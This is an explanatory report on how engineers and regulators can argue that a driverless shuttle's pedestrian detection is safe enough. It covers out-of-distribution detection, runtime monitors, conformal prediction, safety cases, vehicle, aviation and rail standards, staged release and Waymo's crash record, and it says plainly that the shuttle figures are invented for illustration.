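A detector of unfamiliar input measures how far the current image is from the training images, usually by comparing features that a network has extracted. It needs no examples of failure, which is useful because developers cannot collect an example of everything that might appear on the route. The detector is hard to test for the same reason. The National Academies committee notes that designers can struggle to anticipate how novelty will enter a system's operational domain.

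Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar data alone. They defined success as error that approaches the lowest possible level as the algorithm receives more familiar examples, for any unfamiliar data within a stated range. They proved that no algorithm can succeed if the range includes every possible case, because familiar and unfamiliar data can then overlap. Some error is unavoidable where they overlap, and how to minimize it depends on the unfamiliar data, which the algorithm has never received.

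Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. For standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but far too many for this to help in practice. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also gives a positive result for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. It concludes that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

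Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even if the algorithm may use as many examples as each case requires. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many borders between the two. Detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates them, or if they do not overlap and the probability density of one varies smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have properties like these.

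A horse on the shuttle's route would look unlike anything in the training images, so the theory gives some reason to expect that a monitor can flag it. The theory gives no such reason for the man whose coat matches the asphalt, because the image would look like an empty street, which is familiar from training.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of failure. In the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, three detectors of unfamiliar input raised the share of people found in everyday photographs from 64.3 percent to at most 65.5 percent, because YOLOv8 missed many people in ordinary images. But on sketches and pictures of handmade objects, the best of the three did better than the learned failure predictor. The system's makers could reasonably use both methods.

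### Consistency checks and task-aware risk

A consistency check compares outputs that ought to agree. If the radar reports an object where the camera reports none, or a tracked pedestrian vanishes from the middle of the road, at least one output is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the outputs are right, because the same cause can make both channels fail.

Real sensors disagree too often for a vehicle to stop every time. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes an alarm that goes off only when a failure makes the vehicle's planned path dangerous. A monitor first identifies the failure. A second program then builds a plausible alternative scene, for instance one that includes an object the radar reported. The risk estimator predicts how road users might move in both scenes and gives each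 predicted future a risk score.

Let A be the score in the scene as perceived, B the score in the alternative scene, and θ a level that 99 percent of the scores in the perceived scene do not exceed. The estimator calculates

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

R is the probability that the alternative scene is risky when the perceived one is not. It is high if the radar detects something 10 metres ahead in the shuttle's lane, and low if the object is behind a garden wall, in which case the shuttle can drive on. The estimator samples 1,000 futures from each scene and raises the alarm if R exceeds 0.9 with 90 percent confidence.

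Antonante and colleagues tested this estimator on 100 simulated scenarios that they designed by hand and injected with perception errors. The car crashed in 24 scenarios. The estimator raised an alarm in 22 of these, on average 4.72 seconds before the collision. It also raised false alarms in 5 of the other 76. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86. The better of two existing methods caught as many collisions, but only 28 percent of its alarms were correct, so its F1 score was 0.43.

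The test covered only the final step. The researchers supplied the identified failure and made the alternative scene by adding small errors to the true one. A real monitor has to construct that scene from its sensors, and can do so reliably only if at least one part of the perception system was right. The statistical guarantee covers the calculation of R but not the detection of the failure. The test also included only 24 collisions. The monitor missed two, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

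### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a network's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. The set might contain only "fox squirrel" for a clear photograph of a squirrel, but also include several other animals for a blurred one. The shuttle could stop unless the set contained only "empty street".

The 99 percent applies to all images together. If one image in 100 shows a pedestrian, the sets could leave out every pedestrian and still be right 99 percent of the time. The makers should therefore control the share of pedestrians missed. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for object detectors that can do this, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the method's first step separately to each kind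 of weather.

The detector reports objects whose confidence is at least τ. A lower τ means fewer misses and more false alarms. On n labelled images, the developers measure the average share of objects missed, R̂(τ), and choose the highest τ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected share of objects missed in a new image is then at most α, whatever network they use. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new image could just as well have been any of the labelled ones. If the shuttle's makers count encounters instead of images, α is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Even with no misses, the formula then requires 2 million labelled encounters. This is less than the 6 million required by the rule of three because the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of labelled data, rather than with 95 percent confidence.

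Taylor and colleagues allowed the detector to miss 20 percent of objects.

| Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| One threshold for all four, used in fog | 25.1% | not given |
| Threshold from clear days, used at night | 28–36% | not given |
| Thresholds from night images, used at night | within 20% | 43–117 |

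A threshold calibrated on clear days failed to meet its guarantee at night, and the method would not have flagged the failure. Recalibration restored the guarantee but produced dozens of false alarms in every image. The vehicle must also determine which threshold applies, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined the opposite error, false reports of cars by a lidar detector. They chose thresholds that kept false reports below a limit in one condition, then applied the same thresholds in another. When they treated frames as independent, some thresholds let false reports exceed the limit at far distance or in rain. The thresholds that stayed within the limit rejected most of the correct detections, so the planner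 would not receive them. The AUROC did not fall in rain, so a supplier who reported only that score would not have revealed the problem.

Frames from the same drive are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that any limit was met.

### Blind spots that perception and monitor share

The main objection to these monitors is that they may fail on the same objects that the perception system misses. If a man in a dark coat leaves no trace in the camera image, the detector reports an empty street with high confidence, the image resembles the training data, and successive frames are consistent with each other. A monitor can therefore catch 99 percent of misses only if at most 1 percent of them leave no trace in the image.

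A monitor only has to establish that the detector could not have found the man, which can be easier than finding him. The makers could, for example, put up posts along the unlit stretch, paint them as dark as a wet coat and mark them on the shuttle's map. If the camera cannot find a post 8 metres away, it would probably fail to find a man there too, and the shuttle should slow down. This check is easier than detecting pedestrians because the makers know in advance where the posts are.

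Such a check works for causes that affect the whole scene, such as darkness, fog or a dirty lens. It would not reveal that the detector fails on a man crouching to pick up his keys. It would also slow the shuttle whenever those conditions occurred, even if nobody was in the road.

Zimmermann and colleagues' result gives the reply some support. A monitor that used DINO alone raised the share of people found to 69.1 percent, while the one that compared DINO with YOLOv8 raised it to 84.5 percent. The comparison evidently drew on information in the image that YOLOv8 had not used. Such a comparison helps when the model is weak, although the makers might then do better to build the second network into the detector. When the camera has recorded nothing, the monitor needs another source of information, such as a light meter or a thermal camera.

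### Whether there is always a safe fallback

A warning is useful only if it leads in time to a safer action than driving on. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an encounter in which a monitor could intervene only after three consecutive warnings. It never produced three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian. Such a rule reduces false alarms. If 1 percent of frames independently produce a false alarm, a system running at ten frames a second has 360 false alarms an hour, but three in a row only about once in 28 hours. However, the rule also discards genuine warnings that do not persist for three consecutive frames.

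In another encounter, a safety module issued a brake request for crossing animals, but the software selected the original plan because it scored higher. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. The shuttle's monitor should therefore be able to override the planner.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam et al., 2026) combines two monitors that can make a vehicle reconfigure itself, continue with reduced functions or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. The shuttle can do all of these. It can stop within 8 metres, or slow to 5 km/h, at which speed it can stop in about one metre. It has no staff on board, so it can hand over only to a remote operator, who has time to study the scene once the shuttle has stopped.

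Stopping can cause harm, since the shuttle might block an ambulance. And if the monitor stops the shuttle on most wet nights, the town has no reliable night service. So before they sign, the makers would still have to forecast how often the monitor will intervene, which is part of the forecast the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

An aircraft on approach cannot stop, and at 70 metres per second it covers the last 2,300 metres in 33 seconds. If its monitor flags the camera's output as unreliable, the aircraft can break off the landing, climb and try again. This is a safe fallback as long as the aircraft has enough height, engine power and fuel.

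*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an action can be safe for the vehicle now and still leave it unable to complete its mission. A shuttle in that position strands its passengers, but an aircraft still has to land. If fog covers every airport within range, each further attempt brings it back to the same runway with less fuel. The aircraft therefore needs a way to land that does not depend on the camera, such as radio guidance or a pilot, and the monitor has to raise the alarm while there is still time to use it.

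## Arguing the case for approval before the difficulty is known

Even if the shuttle has a good monitor and can always stop, someone has to decide whether it may carry passengers. Suppose this is an engineer at a national approval authority. She cannot watch the shuttle for the 600 years that a direct test of its miss rate would take, so she has to judge a written argument, backed by an audit and a few tests of her own. (The shuttle's numbers are still invented.)

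She needs a target, a list of the conditions in which the shuttle must meet it, test results, and a reason to believe that the results will hold in service. When nobody knows how hard the perception task is, all of these are open to doubt. The makers may have picked a target that no detector can reach, or worded it so loosely that theirs is bound to pass. If they have overlooked the conditions in which the detector fails, the tests will omit them too, and good results will be little evidence of how it performs on winter nights on the unlit stretch.

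### Where uncertainty enters the argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, treat the claim about a perception component as a contract. Whenever the inputs satisfy certain assumptions, such as "the shuttle is on its route and it is not snowing", the outputs must satisfy certain guarantees, such as "perception reports any pedestrian within 8 metres". No realistic detector achieves this every time, so the makers have to show that failures are rare enough. In simplified form, the condition is

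Σ P(i) · F(i) ≤ permitted failure rate

The sum runs over every input i that the assumptions allow. P(i) is the probability of meeting that input in service, and F(i) is 1 if the output violates the guarantee and 0 otherwise.

Nobody can calculate this sum for a real street, because nobody knows P(i). The makers can only measure the share of failures in their own samples, which gives every sample the same weight however common such scenes are on the route. Burton and Herd call the difference between the measured rate and the true one the "assurance gap". Statistics can close part of it, and the rest depends on whether the makers' assumptions are right.

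They use the economist Sheila Dow's four levels of uncertainty to tell the parts apart. The examples here are for the shuttle.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | Whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian, if its miss rate is known |
| 2 | The estimate | How far the true miss rate may be from the measured one |
| 3 | The completeness of the evidence | Whether the recordings include enough wet winter nights |
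| 4 | The structure of the problem | Whether the makers understand what makes a person hard to detect |

Confidence intervals address two of the four levels of uncertainty, chance and the estimate. The third level, the completeness of the evidence, is partly a matter of opinion, and an assessor may have only qualitative judgement for the fourth, the structure of the problem. Burton and Herd would place high confidence in a safety case only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, so a team can run a very long test, report a narrow confidence interval, and still have a weak case.

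Burton and Herd use the example of a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Its makers have to claim that they have defined the range of inputs well enough to write requirements and choose training data. But nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian, so Burton and Herd rate the uncertainty in this claim as potentially severe, and possibly as plain ignorance. The same weakness undermines the argument for a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, because the team would first have to define which inputs are familiar.

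The proposed remedies are to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, to restrict the environment it operates in, and to keep collecting evidence once it is in service. If the shuttle had to stop for anything larger than a suitcase, its makers would not need to define what counts as a pedestrian.

Regulators have trouble with definitions too. In May 2026, UN experts on automated driving considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, according to the session reports in *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The group postponed the question to its next meeting.

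### Judging assurability first

The outline safety case in Burton and Herd's paper includes a claim that the chosen technology and design are inherently capable of meeting the safety requirements, which comes closest to claiming that the task is not too hard. Burton and Herd suggest supporting it with theoretical analysis, experiments, and benchmarks for similar tasks. For the unlit stretch, all of this evidence would be weak. A theoretical limit depends on a model of the camera, a learning curve fitted to early results cannot rule out that the error rate will level off above the target, and benchmark scores cannot be converted into misses per encounter.

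Conventional assurance needs such a claim less, because engineers can write down what each part must do and check it part by part. With a learned detector, the training images largely take the place of written requirements, and no part of the network corresponds to the requirement to recognise people under umbrellas. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, trace such gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the argument and propose additions to the conventional methods, including causal models. They also suggest first judging a system's *assurability*, meaning whether anyone could make a convincing safety case for it. They claim only that the additions, in combination, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

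Assurability is sometimes easier to judge in advance than attainability. At the start of the project, the makers do not know whether any detector can miss as few as one pedestrian in two million. But they can work out that proving it by testing would take 6 million encounters without a miss. One shuttle cannot have that many in its lifetime, so the claim cannot be assured by testing it, even if the detector turns out to be good enough. The makers can then change the claim, the speed or the number of vehicles before they spend anything on training.

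A causal model can expose a weakness that is hard to see in a list of evidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes how to build one as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show the dependencies between them. The nodes include data suitability, model robustness and test coverage. Many of the arrows come from a fault tree, which traces a hazard back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

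Suppose the shuttle's makers offer a road test and a simulation study as two separate reasons to trust the detector. Both use the same list of triggering conditions, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that the list is complete. If it is, each study has a 1 percent chance of being misleading. If it is not, each has a 50 percent chance. Overall, each study then misleads with a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9 percent. An assessor who treated the two as independent would put the chance that both mislead her at 0.35 percent. The correct figure is

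0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5 percent

This is seven times higher because an incomplete list affects both studies. An independent check of the list would strengthen the case more than a third study that used it.

The numbers are the weak point of such a network. Burton and Herd note that such quantitative methods need reliable confidence values for each element of the argument, and that these values are uncertain and subjective. In the shuttle example, nobody measured the 90 percent. The diagram is still useful without numbers because it shows which assumptions support more than one piece of evidence.

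### What the road-vehicle standards require

ISO 21448, which replaced the preliminary ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022, deals with performance insufficiencies directly. Developers set an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as a permitted accident rate, and allocate part of it to perception. They then look for triggering conditions, make the system safe under the known ones, and try to leave as few unknown ones as possible. If too much risk remains, they modify the system or restrict its use and repeat the process. A team can follow this process for years before learning that no version of the system will meet the criterion.

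ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends the approach to components that use artificial intelligence. It covers their requirements, data, design, testing and monitoring, and calls for an assurance argument about the component. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for the whole product and sets out at length what the case must address. It does not set a pass mark for perception, so the makers have to choose one and defend it.

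ISO also has a guide to the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Its scope statement, in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, exempts systems that were in operation or under development before the guide came out. A shuttle project that began before then could therefore ignore the guide, though an assessor might well ask why it did.

None of these documents appears to require evidence before development begins that the target is achievable. This is reasonable, because nobody can yet supply such evidence for a new perception task, and a strict requirement would stop projects that might have succeeded. But the standards could require something weaker, such as a written list of the early findings that would lead the developers to abandon the target. Without one, a team that has spent four years on a detector will be tempted to explain away the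 detector's failures.

### The UN rules and the national ones

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations voted on two texts with the same technical requirements for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ legally. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a group of countries that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to put it into law. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The countries that apply it are likely to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea.

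The forum established the global template on 24 June 2026, with twelve votes in favour and three abstentions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs. The binding regulation is not yet in force in late 2026, so no authority can grant an approval under it. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international federation of motoring organisations, describes both texts as adopted, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

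Under both texts, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, which assessors audit, and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must show through simulation, track tests and road tests that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Assessors check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. UN News (2026) adds that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

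Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, likewise notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric. This leaves makers to decide what "competent and careful" means for their vehicles. Guidance the UK proposed in May 2026 would require makers to explain how they apply the phrase, but would let them choose among different approaches. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists two of these, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour.

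The phrase "competent and careful driver" doesn't give an error rate for the shuttle. Such a driver at 20 km/h would nearly always see a man in a dark coat 8 metres ahead, but nobody has measured whether the driver would miss him once in 10,000 times or once in two million. The makers could therefore choose a reference driver whose record their detector already matches. An approver who suspects this can ask when they chose the driver and whether they already had the test results.

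Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules also prohibit systems that modify themselves by learning on the road. The approver can therefore be sure that the detector in service is the one in the safety case. If that detector turns out to be too weak for the task, the makers have to train a new version and make a safety case for it.

Even how to classify the vehicles is unsettled. Expert groups reporting to the UN forum concluded that urban shuttles may need their own category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*.

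The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to their text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, performance requirements and tests are not enough for systems this complex, so the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Like the UN rules, this requirement applies to a system that has already been designed. An applicant does not have to show at the outset that the design could succeed.

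Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the level of safety by reference to careful and competent human drivers, much as the UN texts do. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* reports that the government still has to develop the secondary legislation and guidance on approval, operator licensing and monitoring. Until it does, the shuttle's makers cannot know in detail what evidence a British approver will accept.

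In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards. As of May 2026, Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force. On 9 October, NHTSA submitted to the UN working group an outline whose possible chapters include the safety case and driverless deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The outline may lead to a federal requirement for a safety case, but it does not itself require anyone to write one.

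Under American law, a federal standard such as NHTSA's rule on emergency braking must be practicable, but this test of attainability applies to the regulator that sets the standard.

### Aviation and rail

An aircraft maker agrees with the authority early in a project on which requirements apply and how it will show that it meets them. This forces both sides to ask, while changes are still cheap, whether the planned evidence would be convincing if favorable, though it does not prove that the design will work. For the shuttle, such a discussion would have brought up the 6 million encounters in the first month.

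The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, takes the same approach to machine learning. Its 2024 guidance has applicants define the operating conditions, set requirements for the data and the model, and verify each stage of training. They should also provide a *generalisation bound*, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its development data. Such a bound comes close to forecasting difficulty, but the general bounds are very loose. Narrowing the margin to the shuttle's budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷ at 99 percent confidence would take about nine trillion independent samples under the formula that Li and colleagues use for their perception contracts.

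The EASA guidance covers systems that assist a pilot or work alongside one, so it does not cover an aircraft that lands by camera with nobody on board. In November 2025 EASA put proposals on AI trustworthiness out for consultation, as a step from guidance towards regulation. Committees of EUROCAE and SAE began writing a joint standard in 2019, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. It concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service, and describes a development process and the evidence that process should produce. An applicant cannot determine beforehand from the standard or the EASA guidance whether a camera will find the runway often enough in haze.

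Railway engineers can often avoid the perception problem. A driverless metro runs on a closed track, usually with barriers or doors along the platform edge, so it needs to recognise a person on the rails less often than the shuttle needs to recognise one in the road. Where the operating company controls access to the track, an assessor can check much of the safety case by inspecting fences and locks.

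European railway law also allows a proposer to argue from experience. To show that a significant change is acceptably safe, the proposer may apply recognised codes of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. A comparison with an existing system is good evidence that the target is attainable, because that system has already attained it. This argument works for another metro on a fenced line, but it would not work for the first train that relies on a camera to find people on an open main line, where the task may be harder than the shuttle's. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs 1.4 kilometres to stop, and at that distance a person fills very few pixels.

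| Rules | What the makers must show | What is settled before development |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | That the remaining risk is acceptable | The criteria, but not whether they are attainable |
| UN, EU and UK vehicle rules | Safety at least equal to a careful driver's, or freedom from unreasonable risk | Little about the particular vehicle |
| US federal vehicle standards | That the vehicle meets each standard | Whether the standard is practicable, which is the regulator's task |
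| Aviation | That the aircraft meets requirements agreed with the authority | How the applicant will show it |
| European rail | That the change is acceptably safe | Attainability, if a similar system is already in use |

The town has more to lose from this arrangement than the approver does. If the makers never reach the target, the approver refuses permission, but the town still has a contract and no night service. The town could ask for an assurability study as a paid first stage of the contract, before either side commits to the rest.

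### A short safety case for the shuttle

The makers cannot support their original claim for 20 km/h, but they may be able to support a claim for a slower shuttle. Suppose that at 5 km/h only one miss in 1,000 causes a serious injury, compared with one in ten at 20 km/h. With two encounters an hour, the town's limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour then permits

10⁻⁷ ÷ (2 × 0.001) = 5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per encounter

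or one miss in 20,000. By the rule of three, 60,000 clean encounters would support that rate. Six shuttles with a person at the wheel could collect them in a year.

**Claim.** On its route, in the stated weather and at no more than 5 km/h, the shuttle causes at most one serious injury in ten million hours by failing to detect a pedestrian.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
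|---|---|---|---|
| At most one miss in 1,000 causes a serious injury | Brake tests, impact measurements, accident records | The people in the records are as robust as those on the route | Records in which one frail pedestrian in 100 is seriously injured at this speed |
| The shuttle misses at most one pedestrian in 20,000 | 60,000 encounters without a miss, with sensor data an independent assessor has checked | The encounters are independent of one another | A few dozen regular commuters account for most of them |
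| The tests cover the conditions on the route | A list of triggering conditions, recordings from every season, staged tests of rare cases | The makers noticed every cause of a miss | A miss whose cause is not on the list |
| The shuttle never exceeds 5 km/h | Tests of a speed limiter that does not depend on perception | The limiter works on the steepest slope | A single measured run above the limit |

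The injury rate is the weakest assumption in the case because the route ends at a hospital, and a patient on crutches may break a hip in a fall that would only bruise a healthy adult. If one miss in 100 caused a serious injury, the permitted miss rate would fall to one in 200,000, and the makers would need 600,000 clean encounters instead of 60,000. The approver should therefore consult a trauma surgeon about the injury rate before seeking more advice from computer scientists.

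One miss during the test year would leave the second claim unsupported until the makers had about 95,000 encounters in total, though it would not prove that the shuttle is too dangerous. They have to agree on this beforehand. Otherwise, someone will probably argue after a miss that it shouldn't count because the pedestrian was behaving oddly.

At walking pace, the trip takes 36 minutes, so most healthy passengers would get there as quickly on foot. But an assessor could check the case for approval, because it relies on the low speed for a hundredfold reduction in risk, which lowers the reliability required of the detector accordingly.

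### Whether a convincing case is possible today

Burton and Herd conclude that the prospects for a convincing safety argument depend on where the uncertainty lies. If the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system's behaviour well, a careful and continually revised argument may eventually be good enough. The same may hold if the network is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. They write that a convincing case for acceptably low risk "is not conceivable based on current methods and technologies" when the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain.

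A deep network that has to find pedestrians on an open street at night seems to belong in that last group. The successful example they mention, a function for controlling a car's chassis, is much simpler, and its developers could determine the properties of the learning method and the environment with high certainty. That judgment dates from 2023, but the more recent paper by Burton and colleagues still starts from unresolved gaps.

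The opposing view is that makers should not be expected to finish the safety case before release. Instead, they should begin under tight restrictions, gather evidence in service, and revise the case as they learn. The UN rules are closer to this view, since they rely heavily on monitoring after approval. The FIA calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and does not regard them as definitive validation of the technology. Waymo's experience gives the view some practical support, since the company gathered most of its evidence on injuries while carrying passengers.

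Burton and Herd themselves recommend staged assurance. They would restrict the environment, the task and the system until a safety case is possible, then lift the restrictions as the evidence grows. If the makers cannot gather enough evidence to show that the system meets its requirements, they may have to renegotiate them, perhaps by adding a second sensor so that the detector is allowed to miss more people. If later evidence contradicts the assumptions, the operator may have to withdraw the system or restrict it further. The disagreement is largely about what has to be true on the first day, when passengers and pedestrians are already exposed to hazards the makers have not yet found.

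After one year without a miss, the shuttle's miss rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At 20 km/h, that rate would cause 0.3 serious injuries a year, or 600 times the limit. At 5 km/h, it would cause 0.003, or six times the limit. At either speed, the makers would be asking the town to accept a risk they have not ruled out, but the risk is a hundred times smaller at 5 km/h.

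A promise to revise the case later does not protect the people who cross the road before the revision. It also does little against rare failures, because a single shuttle may run for decades before one occurs, and near misses may go unnoticed with no staff on board. Staged approval is therefore defensible if the first stage is acceptably safe for reasons that depend little on the detector, such as low speed, a closed lane or a person at the wheel. If the only reason to expect safety on the first day is that the detector did well in tests, Burton and Herd's objection applies in full, and the approver should refuse.

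## Releasing in stages and revising the assessment after incidents

Suppose the approver lets the shuttle carry passengers at 5 km/h. Its makers still want it to run at 20 km/h, and they can collect enough encounters only by running a service. In a *staged release*, an operator starts with few vehicles, easy conditions and human supervision, and expands only when the results meet criteria it wrote down before the stage began. The operator learns how hard the perception task is while low speeds and a small fleet limit the harm.

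### What each stage can reveal

A plan for the shuttle might look like this (the numbers are again invented).

| Stage | Encounters | Miss rate the stage would probably expose | Expected serious injuries, no stopping rule | Expected serious injuries, stopping at the first miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six shuttles, person at the wheel, one year | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | – | – |
| 2. Six driverless shuttles at 5 km/h, two years | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
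| 3. Twenty at 10 km/h, three years | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 4. A hundred at 20 km/h in several towns, six years | 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 3 | 0.1 |

The miss rates in the third column come from the rule of three, so a detector with the listed rate would complete the stage without a miss only 5 percent of the time. The injury columns are for a detector just good enough to have passed the previous stage, assuming that one miss in 1,000 causes a serious injury at 5 km/h, one in 100 at 10 km/h and one in ten at 20 km/h.

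Nearly all the risk comes in the last stage, when the shuttles are fastest and meet the most people. Stopping at the first miss reduces the expected injuries from three to 0.1, but only if someone notices that miss. Nine in ten misses at 20 km/h injure nobody, and there are no staff on board to report them. If the makers find out about misses only through injuries, the expected number of injuries is one, ten times as many as if they stopped at the first miss. They therefore need to search the recordings for pedestrians whom the system detected late. Pedestrians are easier to identify in recordings than in real time, because a person who is hard to make out at 8 metres is often obvious a second later.

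The makers also have to count misses in the same way at every speed. At 5 km/h the shuttle can stop in about a metre, so it is safe even if it first detects a pedestrian at 3 metres, but at 20 km/h it would hit her. For a slow stage to be evidence about a faster one, the makers have to check whether the detector reported each person by the time they were 8 metres away.

The first stage should reveal the common causes of misses if it includes a winter. Running the shuttle without a driver shows how often the monitor stops it, whether remote operators answer queries correctly, and how pedestrians behave around an empty vehicle. Even the fourth stage would have only a 45 percent chance of encountering a cause that produces one miss in ten million.

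If the makers restart the count after every miss, they may eventually get a long enough run without misses by luck. Over ten years of the first stage, a detector that misses one pedestrian in 20,000 has about a four in five chance of completing 60,000 consecutive encounters without a miss at least once. The plan therefore has to state how many attempts are allowed.

### How operators have expanded

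Waymo has logged driverless miles since 2019 and opened its service to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Clubic reports that the service had reached 15 cities by autumn 2026, most recently Las Vegas. Waymo's main public evidence for expanding is a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers.

That comparison excludes motorways, so outsiders could not use Waymo's crash record to judge its expansion onto them. Waymo began driverless motorway trips with its own employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and offered them to passengers from November 2025. In May 2026 it paused motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report. Federal data listed no Waymo incident connected with motorway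 construction in Phoenix, so the company paused service there before any such crash was reported.

Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and plans to add vehicles and places gradually. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla certified the cars as meeting all applicable federal standards. The same day, the agency opened an inquiry into the basis for that certification. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, so the certification is little evidence that the cars can detect a pedestrian at night.

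### The crash record of Waymo's fleet

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Auto.cz converts the results to 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with 2.34 for human drivers. Clubic breaks down the differences by crash type.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes fewer than expected |
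|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Any injury, at junctions | 96% | 390 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 86 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |

Some of these percentages rest on very few crashes. A 93 percent reduction, or 86 fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, implies that Waymo's cars had six or seven such crashes, compared with about 92 at the human rate. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 98 percent.

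Waymo calculated the human baseline itself, from police reports and mileage in the areas where its cars drive. It adjusted for location and type of road, and applied a 32 percent correction for unreported injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75 percent instead of 82, so most of the reduction does not depend on it. According to Auto.cz, Waymo acknowledges that the comparison can't account for every difference, such as the time of day, and that it hardly ever snows in these cities. The record is therefore weak evidence that the service would be safe in a snowy city.

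The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo with human drivers using older data, from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. That figure probably comes from few miles, because the study period ended before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public in March 2025.

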